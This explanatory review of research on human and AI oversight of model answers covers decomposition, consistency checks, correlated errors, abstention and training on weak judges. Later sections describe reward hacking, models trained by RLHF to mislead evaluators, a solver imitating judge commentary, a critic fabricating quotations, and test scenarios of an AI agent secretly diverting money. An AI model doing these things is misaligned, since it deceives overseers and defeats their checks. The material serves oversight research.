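When people compared two ways of splitting a problem but did not try to repair the program, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. A user may therefore be unable to tell whether an AI has split a problem helpfully.

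A good split can also reveal that something is missing. One program handled two special cases in separate, clearly named functions, and people quickly noticed that it needed a third. But these "non-experts" could all program, and someone who couldn't might not have noticed.

The participants also knew that every program was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether decomposition helps people tell right programs from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

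*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) tested more directly how well people check programs, using a mix of correct and incorrect ones. The 20 participants were student volunteers who knew SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. They caught the error in 4 of 11 checks when shown a whole program and in 10 of 11 when shown it in blocks, without rejecting correct programs. A rough test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is probably real despite the small sample.

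*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared interactive explanations with ordinary step-by-step text, and its results were less clear. People were more accurate with the interactive versions for most types of error, but the differences within each type were not significant. These participants, like those in the other two experiments, understood the material, so none of the three experiments shows that breaking a question into parts lets a layperson check work in an unfamiliar field.

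### When the split leaves out the question

Laypeople took part in Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). For one group, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and answered them, and the person then answered those on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model combined all the answers into a final one, so the person never judged the whole question. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and chose their own answer.

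The table shows accuracy on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence.

| | No help | Subtasks | Two likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 35.8% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 20.5% | 24.6% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 26.3% | 38.3% |

Subtasks made no significant difference, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. The two likely answers helped significantly only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, 61% of responses followed one of its suggestions.

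Xu and colleagues write that both aids improved accuracy on these questions, but their figures show that accuracy fell slightly with subtasks. They also suggest that subtasks caused less over-reliance because people did not see the model's answers, but they describe a screen that showed those answers. The lack of an effect is therefore better established than the reason for it.

The change was small overall but differed greatly between types of question. The next table shows the number of questions that most participants answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

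| Type of question | No help | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search (20) | 9 | 11 |
| Long stories (16) | 6 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions (11) | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (12) | 6 | 1 |
| Spotting deceptive AI behaviour (17) | 9 | 0 |

Subtasks worked best on factual questions like the one about Pelosi, where a person could look up each fact and the model could combine them. The gain on stories doesn't show that people judged better, because the model left them only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final accuracy matched the model's own. On some science questions, the model was highly confident in all its subtask answers and left nothing to the person, but its final answer was wrong.

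Subtasks failed completely on deception because the model split up the wrong question. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks on gardening topics such as weeds and deterring cats. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. No subtask in either case was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered them all correctly without addressing that question.

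Without the deception questions, average individual accuracy would have risen from about 25% to 31%, though the difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to ask whether the behaviour in each part of a conversation fits the assistant's stated goal. That could work for this kind of task, but someone has to know in advance what the parts should be about. Leaving that choice to the AI under suspicion would also be risky, because it could split the question in a way that hides its own misconduct. Even without a motive to hide anything, the model in Shi and colleagues' later version of the subtask method lowered people's catch rate.

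### Judging a program by what it does

A judge can answer some questions by observing a result instead of assessing the reasoning behind it. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to let people choose between SQL programs they couldn't read.

Suppose a school wants the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One SQL program lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake in this program, but a person who knows nothing about SQL can see that its output is wrong on a tiny database in which Alice Smith has a cat and Alice Jones has a dog. The program returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets.

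The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI's Codex model writes several candidate programs for a question.
2. Software searches for a small database on which the likeliest candidates give different outputs.
3. A person sees the question, the database and the outputs, and picks the right output.
4. The software raises the probability of programs that gave that output, and may repeat the process with another database.

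The last step allows for human error by using Bayes' theorem:

P(program, given the choice) ∝ P(program) × P(choice, if the program is right)

Suppose Codex gives the faulty pet program a 60% chance of being right and a correct one 40%. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people know the right output 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. With two outputs to choose from, a person would then pick the right one 85% of the time. If the person picks the correct program's output, that program's probability of being right rises from 40% to 79% (0.40 × 0.85 ÷ (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15)).

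In the experiment, 11 university students with no SQL experience watched a 12-minute video and then judged outputs for 240 questions. The databases averaged about eight records. Participants picked the right output 72% of the time. Combining their choices with Codex's estimates identified the right program for 75% of questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice.

Database experts had already written programs for the same questions, and 75% of theirs were right too. The comparison may favour the non-programmers, because two of the researchers decided which programs were correct using the same method the non-programmers had used. The non-programmers also chose from a list, while the experts wrote their programs without Codex's help.

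In Goldman's terms, the method turns an esoteric question about code into an exoteric one about pets. But it can only select from the programs Codex writes, and for 12% of the questions none of them was right. If all the candidates share a mistake, comparing their outputs won't reveal it on any database. The judge also has to recognise the right output, which is easy for pets but may be impossible for a new drug or an economic forecast.

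### Tests, proofs and wrong specifications

Software tests work in a similar way. Someone chooses an input and states the output it should produce, and a computer runs the program and checks whether it produces that output. A user doesn't have to understand the code, but passing the tests doesn't show that the program works on inputs nobody tried.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to follow the program or the proof. The user only has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

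Suppose a clinic asks an AI for a program that sorts its patients by age, and the specification requires each patient in the output to be at least as old as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nobody out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid, even though the program would be useless. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same patients as the input.

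The proof checker can't catch this mistake because it compares the program only with the specification, not with what the clinic wanted. Imagine that 8 of every 100 programs have coding errors and another 2 correctly implement a wrong specification. Requiring a proof would remove the 8 but leave the 2, each with a valid certificate of correctness. Users might then examine those 2 less carefully than they would without a certificate.

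A layperson may also be unable to read the specification, since it is usually in a formal language. An AI could translate it into plain English, but the user would then have to trust the translation. Tests on small examples could help here too, by showing what the specification means in practice.

In one example from Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a question asked which recording company was founded earliest, but the database gave only the years in which orchestras were founded. The experts' program returned the company that recorded the oldest orchestra, which looked plausible. One of the non-programmers noticed and reported that the database couldn't answer the question.

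Participants also found that some questions were unclear. One asked how many friends Kyle had, but the database contained two students called Kyle. Some participants spent a long time trying to guess what such questions meant. A proof could show that a program correctly counts the friends of either Kyle or of both, but only the person who asked knows which count they wanted.

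## Consistency checks, stated uncertainty and abstention

A user who can't judge any part of an answer may still get a sign that it is unreliable. A chatbot might give a different answer when asked again, say that it is unsure, or decline to answer. These signals can help a user suspect an error, which is the first step of checking, but they don't show where the error is. They are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and if people respond to them sensibly.

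### Answers that can't all be true

A consistency check compares answers that should not contradict each other. A user can ask the same question again, rephrase it, put it to another model, or ask several related questions whose answers must obey a rule.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed rules of this kind for models that outperform the people checking them. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament without getting that far. If the model puts the chance of surviving at 30%, at least one of its forecasts must be wrong. Someone who knows nothing about football can spot the contradiction, but not which forecast is wrong.

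Fluri and colleagues write the general form as follows, where f(x) is the model's answer to question x:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

P is a relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy when P holds. If the model's answers break this rule, it has made a mistake, but following the rule is only weak evidence that the answers are right. For example, forecasts of 50% and 80% would pass the World Cup test even if Argentina had almost no chance.

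Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating a board that has no pawns doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the program's recommended move, which was a blunder. Even a beginner could tell that something was wrong with those two estimates.

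When the program searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Users therefore have fewer contradictions to find in a stronger model's answers, although the model may still make mistakes that are consistent with one another.

The user also has to think of a suitable rule. Some rules need only common sense, such as that committing more crimes shouldn't make a suspect more likely to be released on bail. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes broke this rule when asked to make bail decisions. In medicine or tax law, though, a layperson may not know which details should change an answer.

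### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question needs no such knowledge. It can reveal mistakes that a model makes by chance, but not those it makes every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Members of a university computer science course had asked each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases. Those repeated answers were wrong 48% of the time.

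The model was right on 48% of all the science questions and on only 52% of those where agreement was strong. Ding's figures imply that it was right on about 35% of the rest. Asking again was more informative with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its answers were right 72% of the time when agreement was strong and about 38% when it wasn't. These models are much less accurate than the best current ones, so the error rates are out of date. But the comparison shows that consistency can be a weaker sign of a right answer in the more consistent of two models.

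A model can repeat a mistake because it learned a misconception or shortcut from its training data. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the models' preference for certain positions in the list of options. A user could reduce the effect of this preference by reordering the options, but probably couldn't remove a misconception by rephrasing the question.

Repetition adds even less on questions that need a rough numerical estimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 answers from one small model typically contained about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, while 30 answers from different small models contained about as much as 1.65.

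### Why agreement between models can mislead

Asking a different model helps more if its mistakes are different. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong. If e is their error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is:

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

| Per 100 questions | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
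|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| They disagree | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 86% | 80% |

If the errors are independent, the second chatbot disagrees with 16 of the first one's 20 wrong answers, and agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second chatbot disagrees with only eight of them. In both cases, it also disagrees with as many right answers as wrong ones, so the user still has to work out which chatbot to believe.

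The best recent models are closer to the middle column than to the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses to a request. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Shi and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.60, for two other leading models.

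Choosing a chatbot from a different company may not help much. Across six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. They convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For the three models above, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8. The formula measures how precisely the judges' combined votes estimate an average. The result doesn't mean that 1.4 judges could replace the three, and the formula doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

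Raising the effective number of independent judges does not always improve accuracy, either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, that number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 because the weaker models made different mistakes. But they also made more mistakes, and the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

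Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models agreed than they would by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. After adjusting for this, the study still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

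Some of this overlap could come from faulty answer keys. If a benchmark marks a right answer as wrong, every good model will appear to make the same error. When Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested this on weaker judges, which made many real mistakes. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

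Similarity also affects models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers as right or wrong without an answer key, and all nine were more generous to models that resembled them. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. When a user asks one chatbot to mark another's work, the grade may therefore partly reflect how similar the two are.

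The problem also appears in fields where laypeople need help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a person who didn't know the law would have had no reliable way to tell which answer was right.

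For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The human figures come from different questions, and some correlation is unavoidable because unexpected events surprise every forecaster. But three forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.77 provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

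### What people do when answers conflict

People can become more confident when an AI repeats its answer, even without a new reason. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT's help, then tried them again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 47 second attempts, participants changed their answer only three times, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

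Contradictions did prompt some people to investigate. One participant asked whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

The second part of the research was an experiment in which 308 US adults answered eight difficult factual questions. Each question came with a response the researchers had prepared, and half were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

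| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Explanations raised acceptance of both and made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 28.2% if they saw one.

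Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

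About seven in ten participants accepted a wrong answer even though its own explanation contradicted it. Participants were right 30.3% of the time in these cases, compared with 16.7% when a wrong answer had a consistent explanation and about 27% when it had none. The contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect.

The researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, so differences between the questions could explain part of the result. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected right answers just as readily after noticing one. The contradictions were in short, simple texts, and the researchers caution that people may miss them in longer or more technical ones.

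In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when separate answers conflict. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered alone, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the answer in most of their passages.

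| Passages shown | Switched to the AI's right answer | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The conflict led fewer people to follow the AI. But the drop was almost the same whether the majority was right or wrong, so these participants trusted the AI less without getting better at telling when to trust it. Because the groups were small and everyone answered the same question, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on this ability.

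When the passages conflicted, some participants picked the one that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Others counted how many passages gave each answer, including one who was confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". Counting would be reasonable if the passages came from independent sources, but repeated answers from one model may add almost no information.

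Lee and colleagues report that seeing conflicting passages improved comprehension, which they measured with one question about the main answer and two about supporting details. The raw scores were about the same for conflicting and consistent passages, and the improvement appeared only after adjusting for how many passages were correct, among other factors. It was clear with two passages but not with three, perhaps because two conflicting passages leave no majority to follow and so give people more reason to read closely.

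Doubt may be more useful when people can check the evidence straight away. In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues found that people given a written explanation turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had hidden the sources' names.

People who see only that an AI has failed may draw a broader conclusion. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because failing at something simple makes a tool harder to predict. People bid an average of $0.23 to use the AI after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of failures mattered more than whether the diagrams were simple or complex.

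### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model's answer can also include a confidence level, in words or as a percentage. This saves the user from looking for contradictions, but it helps only if the stated confidence is lower when the answer is wrong.

Ding tested how well two signals predicted whether GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 science questions correctly. Agreement across repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and the model's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21. With so few questions, the difference means little, and the 0.21 could be due to chance. Neither signal would have let a user reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

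The wording of stated uncertainty also affects reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", reduced over-reliance when people were looking up information. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* summarises several experiments on uncertain wording and on highlighting doubtful passages, and concludes that only some forms helped people rely on AI appropriately.

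A fall in over-reliance is not enough to show that a warning works, because people may also have accepted fewer right answers. Stating confidence as a percentage may not help either. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a verdict with a confidence level did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong.

### Withholding the answer

Abstention goes further, because the model gives no answer that the user could wrongly accept. It lowers the AI's error rate without requiring users to catch mistakes, but it leaves their question unanswered.

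Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. A novice who accepts all the right answers and catches two of the wrong ones makes eight mistakes. Now suppose the AI withholds its ten lowest-confidence answers, five of which would have been wrong. The novice catches one of the five remaining errors and misses four. If the novice answers the ten unanswered questions alone and gets 40% of them right, that adds six mistakes, for a total of ten, two more than without abstention. If the novice instead takes those ten questions to an expert who is right 90% of the time, the total falls to five.

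Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

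One group's AI always gave advice. The other group's AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions and displayed "No advice available." This group had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
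|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 points among people who felt expert. Among the others, acceptance fell by 5 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues found no similar pattern when they grouped people by the accuracy of their first answers, so people's beliefs about their own skill seem to have mattered more than the skill itself. The experiment therefore provides some of the more direct evidence on perceived expertise, which studies of doctors and tutors could not separate from other differences.

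Among people who felt expert, abstention appears to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice. When their first choice was poor, people whose AI sometimes abstained and people whose AI always advised took the advice about equally often before the first abstention or the equivalent point (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67% in the first group and 41% in the second. These figures come from just 182 decisions, and the decline in the second group was only marginally significant.

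Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, since confident users must decide whether to overrule themselves each time the AI gives advice. People who considered themselves experts rated the effort of using the AI at 2.1 out of 5 when it sometimes abstained and 2.6 when it didn't. But the researchers estimate that this lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference needs another explanation.

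One possible explanation is that the comparison group's AI may have irritated people who felt competent, so they stopped listening to it. On the two decisions where the other AI stayed silent, this one always recommended the other good option, even to people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the group was so small that such an effect could have gone undetected.

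The advice was never wrong, so accepting more of it helped these participants, and the experiment can't show whether abstention changes the catch rate. With an AI that was sometimes wrong, the same change in attitude would also lead people who felt expert to accept more of its mistakes. A real system that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would give better advice the rest of the time, which could justify the extra trust, but the experiment couldn't test this because its abstentions were random.

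### Thinking first and explaining differently

Designers can also try to make users more careful with every answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that "cognitive forcing functions" could reduce over-reliance. These features make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking them to answer the question themselves first.

Thinking first gives people a chance to use what they know, so it probably helps novices least. Lee and colleagues' participants all answered before reading the AI's passages, yet 18 of the 19 who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI consistently gave the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology physicians also answered first, and they caught only about a third of the assistant's errors. Answering first clearly doesn't prevent over-reliance, though people might have done worse without it, since neither experiment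 had a group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

Other researchers have tried to improve the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* studies three forms: highlighting the words that influenced a model, explaining its answer in ordinary prose, and showing its reasoning step by step. It distinguishes between explanations that are plausible (they make sense to people), faithful (they reflect how the model reached its answer), and useful (they help people achieve a goal, such as making better decisions).

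An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's actual reasons. A model might label a medical claim true because the text sounds scientific, then generate a sensible argument about the treatment that hides this bad reason. Faithful highlighting would mark the scientific-sounding words, which could expose the bad reason even to a reader who couldn't assess the treatment.

In the ChatGPT interviews from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, many participants took explanations as at least a rough account of how the model had reached its answer. Some believed this because the explanation had numbered steps or cited sources. Three participants, most of whom knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

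Faithful explanations alone won't help users catch more errors, because users have to recognise a bad reason. The thesis also includes work on explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain. If two sources disagreed about a date, for example, the explanation could direct the user to that date, whereas a warning that the model is 60% confident would leave them to search the whole answer.

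## What happens when AI is trained on the verdicts of weak judges

Accepting a wrong answer as a judge during training has wider effects than accepting one as a user, because it makes the model more likely to give similar answers to everyone else. Training therefore favours the errors that the judge misses, so the judge can catch a smaller share of the model's errors even when checking as carefully as before.

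Training on people's ratings of answers is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because people are too slow to judge every answer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model acts as the judge. Either way, whether an answer is true affects training only to the extent that the judge notices.

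### How approval and accuracy come apart

Take an invented model whose answers are of three kinds. At the start, 60% are right, 39% contain obvious errors, and 1% are wrong but use a trick that this judge finds convincing. The judge approves 80% of the right answers, 20% of the obvious errors and 95% of the tricks. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its chance of approval, then after n rounds:

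share of a kind of answer ∝ starting share × (chance of approval)ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Answers approved | Answers that are right | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 60% | 78% |
| 5 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 85% | 66% | 5% |
| 30 | 91% | 26% | 5% |

Early training helps a great deal because it removes the errors the judge can see. As it does so, the share of errors the judge catches falls sharply, because almost all that remain are tricks. Later, tricks replace right answers because the judge approves tricks slightly more often. The approval rate rises steadily, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was still improving.

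Real training is more complicated, and developers often limit how far a model can move from its starting point. But the last two rows show reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with its judge without doing the task well. Model judges can allow this by accepting wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that about 60–65% of the best three judges' mistakes were of this kind.

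### Models that became better at convincing people

The best-known test with people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. They compared models before and after training on human feedback, using programming problems and questions about long stories. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the true answers.

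Training made the models better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the story questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the stories, the trained model learned to pick or invent evidence for its answers. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty programs that could still pass the simple tests a person might try.

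These models were small by today's standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But the researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone, which makes the result more worrying than if the models had been built to mislead.

Later work found the same pattern without human judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts, and its answers became more convincing but no more correct. The most detailed evidence comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who also tested a remedy.

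### A weaker judge, with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so the setup imitates a supervisor falling behind the system it supervises.

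They compared three kinds of training:

- Judge alone: the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- Judge with critic: the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides.
- True answers: software compares the final answer with the correct one, so there is no judge to fool.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The first two kinds of training never used the true answers, which served only to measure what was happening.

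With the judge alone, reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked early and fell. The judge's verdicts also became less informative. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is a better measure here than the judge's accuracy, because a judge who approved everything would look more accurate as the solver improved. With a critic, the coefficient took much longer to fall, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

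| Training | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows (2.1 of 4.7 points). The lack of a later decline matters more than this modest gain, because a developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training.

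The solver trained with only the judge learned a crude trick, which was to insert commentary that imitated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already checked the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

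Tricks like these may spread easily because they work on any question. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the problems for training, the skill of pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's answers to many others.

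The numbers come from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The estimated probability that the critic raised peak accuracy is 99.87%, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because the analysis treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The solver learned more slowly when it trained with a critic, partly because half of the training went to the critic's role. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it less naturally explains the higher peak.

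A further experiment makes it more likely that the arguments themselves helped. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than fifty words. Adding a critic made the weakened judge more accurate, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised its accuracy further, nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic.

Other remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up reward hacking. Asking the solver for short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered peak accuracy and eventually made the decline worse. Using critics that were not trained alongside the solver worked no better than using none.

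### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues at first set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critics soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the experiment that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. When the critic always wins, the solver gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so it has nothing to learn from.

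Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but the critic remained dishonest and still used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because attacking them brought a higher reward. When paired with the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

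Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. Letting it lie is reasonable as long as a sound solution survives its criticism more often than a faulty one. But they count the critic's crude attempts to sway the judge among the method's main drawbacks. They also acknowledge that a word limit could stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw, which is where a weak judge most needs help.

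Ignorance alone does not explain the critic's tactics. Knowing the truth and getting a weaker judge to accept it seem to be different skills. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its answer.

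### Critics that won by attacking everything

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) gave the critic more freedom. They used easier mathematics problems and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic. The critic spoke last, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The same happened to a stronger judge, but more slowly.

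The solver still improved, and with the weaker judge it ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic. Suppose a judge approves 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. Training needs the judge to favour right answers over wrong ones, and a harsh judge can do that as long as the critic doesn't win every time.

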